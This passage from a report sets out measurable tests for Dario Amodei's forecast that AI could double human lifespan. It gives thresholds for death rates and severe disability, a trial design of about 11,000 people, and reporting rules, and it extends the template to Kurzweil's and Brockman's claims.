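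Amodei allows that AI might double the lifespan before anyone can know it has done so. We therefore need a second, weaker version of the forecast, in which a treatment exists that would let young adults live to 150 if they kept using it. They would have to age at a little under a third of the present speed from age 30. After five years of such treatment, 70-year-olds would have a death rate 26% lower than they otherwise would, equal to that of people aged about 71 and a half instead of 75. A trial would need about 11,000 people to detect the difference in deaths.

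Amodei gives no health thresholds, so the ones below are this report's own. They require that people spend no more years severely disabled than they do now. In the first version, people would live for 85 years after age 65, up from about 20, so the share of people over 65 who are severely disabled would have to fall by about three-quarters.

| | Life expectancy reaches 150 | A treatment exists that could take young adults to 150 |
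|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027, or a later date that Amodei announces for powerful AI | The same |
| Deadline | Ten years after the start | The same |
| Population | Americans aged 65–84, including those in care homes | About 11,000 people aged 70 in a randomised trial |
| Measures | Death rates, and the share who need help with basic tasks such as dressing | The same, compared with a placebo group |
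| Survival threshold | Death rates 99.8% lower than at the start | Death rate 26% lower after five years of treatment |
| Health threshold | Share with severe disability 75% lower | Severe disability delayed by at least as long as death, about 3.5 years |
| Interim sign | Death rates 95% lower after five years | Trial fully recruited within five years |

The United States is a good choice for the first version because its yearly Medicare survey already covers care homes. The interim sign assumes steady progress, with death rates halving about every 14 months. If Amodei expects most of the decline in death rates to come late, he could propose a different path in advance.

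Someone other than an AI company should run the test and publish separate results for men and women and for rich and poor. The survey questions should stay the same for the whole ten years. If they have to change, interviewers should use the old and new wording side by side for at least a year, so that researchers can separate the effect of the new wording from real changes in health. To judge how much of any improvement is due to AI, researchers would also have to list the new treatments in use, estimate each one's effect from trials, and establish what AI contributed to each treatment.

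The same template would work for Kurzweil's forecast of escape velocity, with death rates at every age falling by at least 8% a year from 2032. Brockman's remark about death becoming a choice would need a date first.

The results should also include how far a forecast missed. If death rates at every age fell by 58% in ten years, Americans would live about ten years longer. That gain would fall far short of Amodei's forecast, but it would still be nearly eight times what Britain's statisticians assume for a normal decade.
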